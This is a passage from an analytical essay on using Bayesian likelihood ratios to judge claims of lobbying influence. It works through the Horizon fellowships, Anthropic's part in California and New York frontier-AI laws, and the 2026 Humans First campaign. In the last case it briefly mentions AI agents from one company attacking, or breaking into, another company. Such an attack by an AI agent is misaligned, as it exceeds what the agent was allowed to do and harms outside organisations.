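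Two years later the Washington Examiner reused Tim Stretton's remark about a conflict of interest without naming Politico. It also repeated Horizon's defence that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", which Zwetsloot gave to Bordelon in 2023, and a 2023 description of Matheny as a "luminary" of effective altruism. An evaluator who treated the two articles as separate sources would count both the accusation and the denial twice. The Examiner's count of congressional offices, its profiles of two fellows and its question to Senator Banks's office were new, and those are the parts to weigh separately.

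#### How repetition builds authority in science

Scientists have the same problem even though they cite their sources. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease. He mapped all 242 English-language PubMed papers that discussed the belief and the 675 citations between them. Those citations formed 220,553 different paths that supported the belief.

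Greenberg found three distortions behind this apparent authority. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened the belief (citation bias). Papers with no data on the question repeated the belief (amplification). Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were fact (invention). He found the same distortions in grant applications to the National Institutes of Health. The coverage of Horizon has a counterpart to each: the denials missing from Fortune, the five retellings, and the loss of the word "appear".

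*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces irrigation figures through chains of citations to the document where each chain ends. Some chains end at a document that gives the figure without a source, and others at one that doesn't contain the figure at all. An evaluator can trace the claims in a dozen press articles the same way in an afternoon. Only the articles at the ends of the chains, and any along the way that did their own reporting, should get their own likelihood ratio.

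### When a statement counts as against interest

A statement against interest, which hurts the speaker's standing with its audience, can have a very high likelihood ratio. Suppose the think tank's director tells a hostile Senate committee, under no pressure, that her staff wrote the clause. The evaluator might give her a 10 per cent chance of saying this if it were true and a 0.5 per cent chance if it were false. The ratio is 20, so her statement would raise the probability that her staff wrote the clause from 20 per cent to 83 per cent. If she doesn't say it, the evaluator learns very little, because there was a 90 per cent chance she would keep quiet even if it were true.

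Her boast to her staff doesn't qualify, even though it embarrassed her later, because she expected only her staff to hear it, and they were pleased. Matheny's remark to RAND employees in October 2023 is a real case of this. The harm to him came from a leak that he presumably did not foresee, so it could not have discouraged him from exaggerating.

Some statements sound like admissions but carry no risk for the speaker. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that he hoped for a day when programmes like his "are no longer necessary". Few directors hope for that, but the remark makes Horizon look public-spirited, and nobody could hold him to it. A spokesperson for Georgetown's technology think tank, which Matheny founded, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor. That was riskier to say, because the reporter was writing about donors' influence. It settles who the largest donor was, but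 it is very weak evidence that the money changed the think tank's research, which she denied.

Speakers can also admit something small to make it more believable when they deny something larger. RAND's admission that it recommended provisions for Biden's order is strong evidence that it did. It is much weaker evidence that RAND did nothing more, since RAND had good reason not to admit more.

The ratio for a self-serving statement can still be high if the evaluator has good reason to trust the speaker. Fairfield and Charman give an example from Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. A finance ministry official and the former president both told Fairfield that the president had forced the change by publicly challenging the opposition over inequality. This story flatters the government, but Fairfield and Charman judged the statements ten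 times more likely if it was true, because they trusted the two men's knowledge and sincerity. They treated the two interviews as one piece of evidence, since a president and his ministry would have talked to each other. Ten seems generous for politicians describing their own success, given how much credit members of Congress claim for spending they had little say over. A reader of a nonprofit's annual report who has never met its writers should use a much lower ratio.

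### Silence, refusals and agreement

An evaluator can assign a likelihood ratio to a refusal to comment, as to any other evidence. Senator Blumenthal's office refused to discuss its fellow's part in the licensing plan, while two other offices readily explained that their fellows worked mainly on other subjects. Many offices never discuss their staff, so the refusal is only slightly more likely if the fellow helped with the plan than if not, perhaps 90 per cent against 70. That would raise an evaluator's probability that the fellow helped from 20 per cent to 24.

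Open Philanthropy and Horizon answered Bordelon's questions at some length but did not immediately respond to the Daily Caller News Foundation about the same allegations. Their silence may reflect a short deadline or dislike of the outlet, but it can't mean they had no answer, since they had already given one to Politico.

Refusing one question while answering the rest is more informative than refusing them all. Zwetsloot replied to several of Bordelon's points but not to the one about Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's money. An 80 per cent chance of skipping that question seems reasonable if the share was large, and 30 per cent if it was small, so the omission favours a large share by a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Horizon's funding records later pointed to a large share, so the inference would have been a good one in this case.

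Agreement between opponents is strong evidence when at least one of them loses by agreeing. Open Philanthropy never disputed that it had paid for the first fellows, so an evaluator can treat that as known. But opponents may also agree because the point suits them both. Supporters and critics told Bordelon that the network had grown because Washington lacked staff who understood technology. That is probably true, but Horizon can cite the shortage to justify its programme, and critics can cite it to explain why the programme is dangerous. Neither side had a reason to deny it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

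### Objections to the numbers

The obvious objection is that the evaluator made the numbers up, and Fairfield and Charman accept much of it. They write that assigning figures to qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", that the figures may disguise vagueness with false precision, and that giving a range only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. Their calculation for one Chilean reform took more pages than the original article, which also covered three other cases. In their experience, a day or two of training was not enough, and people could get worse at reasoning before they got better.

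Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, was harsher and concluded that the method in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Her complaint was partly that researchers could learn other skills in the same time. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that she had misunderstood parts of the method, and took a much more favourable view of it.

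The critics are right that small errors build up. If an evaluator has four clues and gives each a ratio of 1.5, a starting probability of 20 per cent rises to 56 per cent. Ratios of 2 raise it to 80 per cent, and ratios of 3 to 95 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which of those ratios fits a newspaper quotation. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that the difference between even odds and odds of about 5 to 4 was the smallest that people can judge reliably. The denial in the invented case changed the odds by less than that, so an evaluator could leave it out.

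An evaluator who doesn't use numbers still has to decide how much a boast counts. With numbers, a colleague can see that decision and disagree with one part of it. Fairfield and Charman expect the method to be most useful for this, because two people who reach different conclusions can find out whether they disagree about the starting probability or about a particular source.

#### Choosing the prior

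Starting with equal probabilities gives different results depending on how the evaluator divides up the alternatives. If the only possibilities are that the think tank supplied the clause or that it didn't, each starts at 50 per cent, and the accusation, boast and denial raise the probability that it did to 80. Suppose instead that the think tank supplied it, another group did, the senator's staff wrote it, or the staff copied it from an older bill. Each possibility now starts at 25 per cent, and the same evidence raises the think tank's probability to 57 if it counts equally against all three rivals.

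Fairfield and Charman reasonably suggest that an evaluator can justify a prior from background knowledge, try several priors, or publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. Publishing only the ratios suits a dispute in which readers already hold strong opinions. If the evaluator reports that the evidence multiplies the odds by four, neither Sacks nor Horizon's director can dismiss that figure as the product of a biased prior.

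The ratios also depend on which rival explanations are named. The Chilean opposition had blocked the end of the subsidy several times before 2005. Fairfield and Charman judged those refusals about 1,000 times more likely under their own explanation than under the theory that Chile's parties habitually seek consensus, since the parties had the same habit in the earlier years. Against the theory that the rich had less at stake by 2005, the ratio was only about 2. Similarly, the 10^26 threshold in both Alstott's testimony and Biden's order is decent evidence for RAND's influence if the rival explanation is that officials picked a number at random, but almost no evidence if the rival is that both took it from an earlier paper.

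#### Influence comes in degrees

Bayes' rule needs claims that are either true or false, but influence is usually partial, so an evaluator can list degrees of influence that exclude each other. Suppose that before the boast there is a 60 per cent chance that the think tank had no effect on the clause, a 30 per cent chance that it changed a few words, and a 10 per cent chance that it changed what the clause required. Suppose also that the director would boast in 20 per cent of cases if the think tank had no effect, and in 60 per cent if it had a small or large effect. After the boast, the chances are 33, 50 and 17 per cent.

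The boast made some influence much more likely, but a small effect is still three times as likely as a large one. A vague claim such as "we informed the order" can't help an evaluator tell which it was. Headlines about a takeover are often based on this kind of evidence.

IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from a development research institute, adds that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. A 70 per cent chance that a group influenced a clause does not mean that the group deserves 70 per cent of the credit, or that it raised the bill's chance of passing by 70 percentage points. Claims at the decisiveness level need other evidence about what would have happened without the group, such as the lawmaker's earlier position.

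Evaluators have already used the method on campaigns despite these limits. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) sets out explicit criteria for testing claims that a programme contributed to a result. BetterEvaluation, under the same title, describes the paper's example, a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

### When words are enough

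If all the evidence is weak, or all of it strongly supports one explanation, a calculation will only confirm what a careful reader can already see, as Fairfield and Charman acknowledge. A calculation is useful when the evidence conflicts, when two evaluators disagree, or when an evaluator suspects that repetition has made a claim seem better supported than it is.

Otherwise a ranking in words will do. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, describes four tests that can serve as one. Besides the hoop and the smoking gun, they are the straw in the wind, which is suggestive either way, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Fairfield and Charman think the labels unnecessary because evidence varies by degree. The ranking below keeps to degrees, and its ratios are only a rough guide:

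| Description | Rough ratio | What 20% becomes | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing | 1 | 20% | A repeated report, a routine denial |
| Weak | 2 or less | 33% at most | An opponent's accusation, a refusal to comment |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | 33% to 71% | A boast to people who could check it |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | 71% to 96% | A costly admission by somebody who took part |
| Close to decisive | More than 100 | Above 96% | A dated draft with the same unusual wording and no other known source |

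Fairfield and Charman would reserve "decisive" for ratios of around 1,000. The accusation, boast and denial in the invented case have a combined ratio of only about 4.

### Why the truth need not lie in the middle

When one side alleges a takeover and the other denies any role, the evidence gives no reason to settle on the midpoint of "some influence", though doing so can look balanced. In the invented case, the accusation and denial without the boast raise the evaluator's estimate from 20 per cent to 25. The final 50 per cent comes from the boast and the prior, not from averaging the two sides' positions.

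Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. If the lobbyist accuses the think tank of writing the whole bill instead of one clause, the midpoint moves from half a clause to half a bill without any new evidence. A press office can move it the other way by denying contacts that took place. In some disputes one side is simply right, as the critics were about who paid the first fellows.

### Wording a finding

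A finding should name the act and its level, give a range, and explain what would change it. Phrases such as "played a role in" or "has links to" leave readers to choose the level for themselves, and they will often choose the highest. For RAND and the 2023 executive order, a finding with numbers might read:

> RAND probably influenced the wording of some provisions in section 4 (text level, 55 to 85 per cent). For the low figure, the evaluators assumed a starting chance of 20 per cent and judged RAND's concession that it recommended provisions to be five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For the high figure, they used 40 per cent and ten times. They gave no extra weight to articles and letters that repeat Politico's reporting. A RAND draft that predates the order and contains an unusual detail, such as the 10^23 threshold, would raise the estimate above 95 per cent.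 A White House draft that predates RAND's first contact and contains the same provisions in the same words would lower it below 20 per cent. The evaluators did not estimate the probability that the order would have been weaker without RAND, because nobody has published the earlier drafts.

For Horizon and the Senate licensing plan, where the evidence is thin, words are enough:

A Horizon fellow worked in the office of a senator who proposed licensing AI developers (presence level, settled). The evidence that the fellow wrote any of the proposal is weak, consisting of a general job description and the office's refusal to comment. It has barely changed the evaluators' initial view that a fellow might well have helped with drafting but probably did not originate the idea. Dated drafts with the editors' names, or an account from a colleague who worked on the proposal, could change this finding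 in either direction.

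## Worked case: did Anthropic cause the wave of state AI laws?

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He also accused the company of a capture strategy built on fear, as Pietsch (2025) reported the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The post contains four claims: that states were in a frenzy of regulation, that it was hurting startups, that Anthropic was the main cause, and that Anthropic wanted the rules for its own benefit. "Principally responsible" is a claim at the decisiveness level, and Sacks offered no evidence for it in the post.

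### What each side wanted that October

Sacks was answering an essay Jack Clark had published the day before, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark wrote that something "fiendishly complex" happens inside AI systems and that he found this very scary. A reader could agree with him without wanting any state AI laws.

Sacks wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and he was losing. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had yet to sign or veto a similar bill, so an attack on that bill's supporters was well timed.

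Anthropic wanted a national transparency standard and, in the meantime, state laws that resembled it. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He explained the company's reasons but did not address how much its backing had mattered. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended the law's exemption for smaller companies and said that Anthropic had "proposed an early version of it".

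### Counting the wave

Whether Anthropic caused the wave depends on what the wave consists of. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted under 200 state AI bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. States enacted 99 of the 2024 bills and 144 of the 2025 ones. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 laws into four groups:

| What the law does | Laws in 2025 | Share |
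|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes and other specific misuses, mostly deepfakes | 67 | 47% |
| Places duties on private companies that build or use AI | 28 | 19% |
| Places no duties on anybody, for example by setting up a study group | 27 | 19% |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 22 | 15% |

Two of the year's 144 laws (1.4 per cent), SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

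The count of bills looks much the same. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, excluded deepfake crimes and bills that only mention AI, and still found 210 bills that could affect companies. Their category shares were 2.9 per cent for frontier or foundation models, 5.4 per cent for AI safety, 9.6 per cent for employment and 3.8 per cent for chatbots. The smallest category's share was 0.4 per cent, less than one bill in 210, so some bills must have more than one label. The percentages fit a total of about 239 labels, which would mean roughly seven frontier labels and 13 safety labels. At most about 20 bills would then have either label, compared with about 23 for employment.

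In *CR AI Policy Tracker*, Rubenstein (2024) counted 111 deepfake bills by early September 2024, of which governors had signed 34. He also counted 35 bills to set up task forces or studies and 20 on automated decisions, three of them only about hiring. No state enacted a frontier-model law that year, because Newsom vetoed the one that reached him.

Sacks might reply that nobody minds a law against fake nude images, and that he meant rules that burden AI companies. That is a fair reading. The following December, Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws but said the federal government should leave child safety to the states (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Counting only the 28 laws that bind private companies raises the frontier share to 7 per cent. The result is the same using the much stricter count in Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal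 to Passage*, which covers 27 laws between 2023 and 2025 that affect private AI companies.

Most of the others are narrow. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists laws that bar insurers from using an algorithm alone to refuse medical care, and one that requires food delivery apps to provide a human to handle complaints. A company's warnings about catastrophe seem to have little to do with either.

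If Anthropic had caused the wave indirectly, by frightening legislators about AI in general, the bills should mostly be about the things it warns of, and they aren't. States had also been legislating on AI since at least 2019, according to News From The States, two years before Anthropic existed. Republicans were the main sponsors of about 40 per cent of the enacted bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, which doesn't look like the work of one company that the White House considered an enemy.

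The more plausible indirect route is through Congress. Amodei campaigned against the moratorium, and if it had passed, states could have enforced few of these laws. The moratorium came closer to passing than the lopsided vote suggests, since senators had nearly agreed on a shorter version the day before and most of them switched once that deal collapsed. But governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups also fought it, and the side defending the status quo, as Anthropic was, usually wins.

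### Colorado as a check

If Anthropic or the safety community were behind state AI law generally, their influence should show in the broadest law of 2024, Colorado's SB 205. The law, which Governor Jared Polis signed that May, requires companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Trump used it as an example of what was wrong with state AI laws when he issued his December 2025 order.

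The law came from other people. State lawmakers wrote in an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they had been working together on AI since 2022. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told supporters in an email preserved in a public archive that it had collaborated with partners in developing the bill. CDT had reason to overstate its role to supporters, but the claim is modest and the group had worked on algorithmic discrimination for years.

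An accuser could still link the safety community to the Center, because one of the first Horizon fellows worked there. But that fellow worked on government technology, and the link does not show that the community influenced Colorado's law. The law did not start a trend, either. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, no other state enacted one, and Colorado's legislators delayed their own law and then cut it back in 2026.

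### Who started the frontier bills

This leaves the frontier laws, where the charge has a much better chance. The main public dates are these:

- September 2023: Scott Wiener, a California state senator, files SB 294, an outline of a safety law for advanced AI.
- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047. Its official sponsors are the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode and Economic Security California Action.
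- May 2024: The state Senate passes it by 32 votes to 1.
- 23 July 2024: Anthropic writes that it will support the bill only if Wiener amends it.
- 15 August 2024: An Assembly committee amends it heavily.
- 21 August 2024: Amodei writes to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweigh its costs, but that he isn't certain.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it and asks a group of experts to advise the state.
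- Early 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduce the RAISE Act.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, and Newsom's experts publish their final report.
- 7 to 9 July 2025: Anthropic publishes a proposed national transparency framework, and two days later Wiener adds safety disclosures to SB 53.
- 8 September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53, five days before the legislature passes it.
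- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it.

Anthropic first appears in this history ten months after Wiener's outline, when one chamber had already passed the bill almost unanimously. It could have encouraged him privately before that. Wiener has said that people in San Francisco's AI industry first raised the subject with him at dinners and meetings. Some of them may have worked at Anthropic, so an evaluator would want to know who attended. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026 and had reason to present his bills as the product of his own listening. But he doesn't deny having had help, and California's custom of naming sponsors makes part of that help public.

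The sponsors come mostly from the safety community. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. Encode is harder to classify, because it began in 2020 by opposing the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system. Economic Security California Action works on economic inequality and wanted the public computing cluster that the bill would have created. Encode and Economic Security also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, but the Action Fund did not.

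A sponsor in Sacramento usually helps to write the bill, brings witnesses and counts votes, so influence on the text here is as well established as it can be without the drafts. The RAISE Act shows the same influence indirectly. As passed in June 2025, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and SB 1047 had used the same two thresholds together. The 10^26 threshold alone would be weak evidence because it was also in Biden's executive order, but the pair suggests that the RAISE Act drew on SB 1047.

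#### The experts' report

Newsom's working group complicates the origin of SB 53. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system, all of which are in SB 53.

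When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that Wiener was putting the group's "trust but verify" principle into law. It suited Anthropic to credit a panel chosen by the governor who had to sign the bill, but the claim is also probably right about the politics, since Newsom would have had trouble vetoing a bill that did what his own advisers had recommended.

The two-day gap in July is more awkward for Anthropic. Its framework and Wiener's new text both asked the largest developers for published safety plans, reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's staff could not have built the amendments on the published framework in two days, so they had probably talked with Anthropic beforehand, and both had probably worked from the experts' report. Emails between the company and Wiener's office from that spring would show which mattered more.

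An accuser might also point out that Cuéllar later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The tie is worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence about a report finished in June 2025, because Anthropic would want to hire a former California Supreme Court justice who knows AI policy whether or not he had done the company a favour.

### What Anthropic changed

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced the text of a state bill comes from August 2024, when the committee weakened SB 1047. In its July letter, the company had objected to the bill's new state agency for frontier models and to letting the attorney general sue before any harm had occurred. The committee removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Wiener then said the changes addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

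Wiener had an incentive to say this, because he wanted undecided colleagues to believe that industry had been heard. But anyone can compare the letter with the amended bill, and they match well. So Anthropic did influence a state AI bill, and it used that influence to get lighter rules. A year later it still described SB 1047 as "plagued" by prescriptive technical mandates. This doesn't fit Sacks's account, but it does fit a different accusation, that a company with access to legislators gets rules it can accept.

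For SB 53, the main evidence is Amodei's remark about the revenue exemption. It helped his argument that the company wasn't harming startups, but it was also an admission that Anthropic had a part in the bill's wording, which a company accused of writing its own regulations would normally avoid making. The July framework supports him up to a point. It suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, but the signed law set it at $500 million, and the public record does not show who raised it.

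Anthropic's response to the RAISE Act is evidence against the claim that the company caused the state laws. In June 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill, Clark said that Anthropic had taken no position on it, but complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it didn't cover small companies. A firm principally responsible for the state laws would not have criticised one of the two while the governor was deciding whether to sign it. Anthropic welcomed the law only after Hochul had settled on a version closer to California's.

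### What the opponents changed

Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047. Investors warned founders that they could go to prison for false statements about safety. The bill made such statements perjury until the August amendments removed that clause. The amendments also addressed a leading complaint of investors and open-source developers by protecting companies that modify somebody else's open model at modest cost.

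The opponents' biggest success was getting the veto they had asked for. Newsom said the bill regulated models by size and could miss smaller, more dangerous ones. This wasn't the investors' main argument, but a governor who had simply given in to donors would also look for a reason of his own.

They can also claim credit for much of SB 53, because of what Wiener left out. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans, report incidents and keep their promises. A version from the summer of 2025 also required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers deleted that requirement in early September, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI, which had asked Newsom to align the state's rules with federal ones, got a clause that lets California accept a federal incident-reporting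 scheme in place of its own. After the signing, OpenAI said it could "live with" the law.

The New York bill was weakened the most. As passed, it banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul accepted a version that dropped the ban and lowered the fine to $1 million. IAPP called the bill's alignment with California's law a "Sacramento effect". Technology companies had lobbied Hochul for months, so they probably influenced these changes, but any cautious governor might have copied the existing California law. A super PAC later spent money against Bores, but too late to affect the bill.

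### Illinois and California in 2026

In 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws and adds yearly third-party audits. The startup advocacy group Engine reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that the audits begin in 2028 and that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. OpenAI described the arrangement as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for everybody. In September California's governor signed further AI bills that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

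The idea of outside checks came before the companies' support for it. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have set up independent bodies to certify AI developers, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. Each bill had passed one chamber by October 2025.

These laws fit Sriram Krishnan's version of the charge better than Sacks's. Krishnan claimed that safety groups would slip in national rules through California. The rules did spread from California, but openly, through bills with public hearings and named sponsors. Krishnan also left out that companies helped spread them, because a firm that has to obey one state's law would rather the next state copied it.

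Frontier laws are still a small share of state AI laws. Babwah Brennen counted 109 state AI laws in the first half of 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots, and found that only Illinois was about to enact a full frontier law. Connecticut had adopted just the whistleblower protections.

### What joint support does to the capture charge

Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was repeating the charge in August 2026. He claims that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which eliminates startups and open-source competitors. The mechanism he describes is clear enough to test.

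SB 53 mostly does not affect startups. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Amodei overstated this slightly when he wrote that the law exempts every smaller company. A small firm that trained such a model would still have to publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, though very few startups could afford to train one. Startups that build on other companies' models might be hurt if a large developer released fewer open models to avoid the paperwork, but disclosure rules seem unlikely to have that effect.

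OpenAI's endorsement in Illinois is decent evidence against the claim that only Anthropic can comply. OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival and would have had strong reason to resist a rule designed to hurt it.

However, the same support makes a different charge more plausible. When an industry's two leading companies both like a regulation, it may cost them little and may help them head off something stricter. The best evidence for this is the statement in Anthropic's own endorsement that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that it and other large developers already followed. Rules like that could raise costs for a large competitor that publishes less, such as xAI or Meta, and could let incumbents tell Congress that the problem is solved.

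Whether this amounts to capture depends on whether something else would have served the public better, and people who worry about AI disagree about that. Those who think liability and audits are essential will see SB 53 as a law that industry hollowed out, while those who think governments need information before they can regulate well will see it as a sensible first step that some companies happened to support. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detailed disclosure of tests than the bill required. This is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't help hollow out the law, because asking for more in a press release is easy.

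Joint support is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Companies often endorse a bill once it is mild enough or certain to pass. Anthropic backed SB 53 in the last week of the session, and OpenAI accepted the law after Newsom signed it. Neither company's approval could have caused the earlier votes.

### Findings by level

| Level | Anthropic, frontier-model laws | Safety groups, frontier-model laws | Either, on state AI law as a whole |
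|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Settled | Settled: named sponsors | Settled, on a few bills |
| Access | Settled: letters that Wiener answered | Settled | Little evidence beyond the frontier bills |
| Text | Strong for the softening of SB 1047; probable for SB 53's revenue exemption; weak for the RAISE Act | Strong for SB 1047 and SB 53; probable for the RAISE Act | Two of the 144 laws of 2025 |
| Decisiveness | Unlikely | Probable for the existence of SB 1047; uncertain for the later laws | Almost certainly not |
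| Capture | Weak as Sacks states it; moderate for the milder charge that large firms got rules they could easily live with | Weak: the groups are not regulated, and opponents removed much of what they wanted | No evidence |

The strongest argument that Anthropic was decisive is that Newsom vetoed the previous bill when most of the industry opposed it, but signed SB 53 when a large Californian AI company publicly supported it. But SB 53 was also much weaker, his own experts had recommended its main ideas, and OpenAI's opposition had softened. An evaluator might put the chance that he would have vetoed SB 53 without Anthropic's endorsement at 10 to 15 per cent. That estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and a record of what Newsom's staff discussed with Anthropic that September could change it substantially.

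The case that the safety groups were decisive is stronger. Wiener had his outline before the sponsors were public, and he might have written some AI bill without them. But he is much less likely to have written one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, with thresholds that other states then borrowed. The evidence would largely have supported Sacks if he had blamed the safety community for the frontier laws and dropped the frenzy.

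## Worked case: were the 2026 calls for a slowdown coordinated?

In 2026 two publications accused the AI safety community of hiding its part in the campaign against fast AI development. In March The Dossier, a newsletter by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, claimed that staff of the Center for AI Safety had built Humans First, a group trying to win over conservatives. In October the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had engineered the public case for a slowdown after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The first claim is largely true. The evidence for the second is mostly a list of acquaintances, although the reporters also found signs of planned publicity that an evaluator should take seriously.

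### Organising and manufacturing

Somebody has to write an open letter, build its website and ask people to sign, so coordination alone is not wrongdoing. Accusers usually imply something worse, either that the organisers hid their involvement or that the event was fake.

| Kind | What people did | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open organising | Arranged a letter, group or protest and told the public who they were | A statement naming the organisers, published before anybody exposed them |
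| Undisclosed organising | Arranged it and left out a role that the audience would have wanted to know about | Records of the role, and launch material that omits it |
| Manufacturing | Staged the event, or paid or deceived its apparent supporters | Instructions or payments from before the event, or participants who knew the claims were false |

One campaign can mix these. For example, a company's agents can carry out a real break-in at another company while advocates privately agree on how to publicise it. Shared employers, donors and friends help an evaluator guess who might have organised something, but not which kind of organising it was, because they are common in all three.

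### Who built Humans First

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel reported that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who both worked at the Center for AI Safety, had incorporated Humans First in California. The Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Humans First website did not mention the group's founders. Schachtel concluded that Humans First was a "censorship vehicle" for getting left-wing rules past conservatives. David Sacks shared the accusation in a post with more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called it "troubling".

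Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers of Humans First, soon confirmed that the Center had incubated the group and lent it money, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The admission hurt him, because he was trying to build a grassroots movement in the same week that a White House adviser called it a front. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the conservative writer Joe Allen dated his talks with Zhang and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, to the summer of 2025. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads another safety group, said that members of the Center had asked him who could run the conservative half. He suggested Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped to organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021.

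These three men each knew something first-hand, so their accounts count separately, unlike the retellings of Bordelon's article. Any bias the outlets had ran opposite to Schachtel's. Transformer disclosed in its article that Coefficient is its main funder. Schachtel wrote that Tarbell pays the NBC reporter's salary, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists NBC News among the newsrooms where Tarbell places fellows. Reporters with those ties had no reason to invent a connection that embarrassed a safety group. An evaluator could put the chance that the Center's staff created Humans First above 95 per cent.

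#### What the confirmation left out

In a follow-up article, The Dossier claimed that NBC had acknowledged the core of its work, including the $12 million and the aim of making safety ideas palatable to conservatives. NBC's reporter had attributed that aim to Schachtel and had not mentioned the money. Schachtel also wrote that nobody had disputed his findings on the merits, although Allen had told NBC that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged".

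The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) says that Humans First grew out of a project set up by the Center, and then that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. "Its" could refer to the Center or Humans First, and other evidence supports only the first reading.

The denials have gaps too. The Center replied on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better, but the reply did not address who founded Humans First. Kremer told the Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years, and that Humans First had already spun out when she joined. But by Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so the "several years" were at most about three and a half and perhaps only two. The Center's staff were also still looking for a conservative leader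 when Steinhauser suggested Kremer. As of the summer, Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

Schachtel's story about a Trojan horse for the right also fits poorly with the early months of Humans First, which began with both a left wing and a right wing. A Spitfire News reporter who went to its New York meeting in March thought the audience leaned liberal, and noted that all three organisers who spoke had backgrounds on the left. The group became purely conservative only in April, with Kremer as chair. Transformer reported that accusations of astroturfing (fake grassroots support) seemed to have played a large part in that change, though Kremer said the two sides worked too differently.

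Most of the supporters' opinions predated the group. Allen was using the phrase "humans first" by May 2025, and a Pew poll that year found 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. Schachtel wrote of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This concession deserves weight because it comes from a hostile writer.

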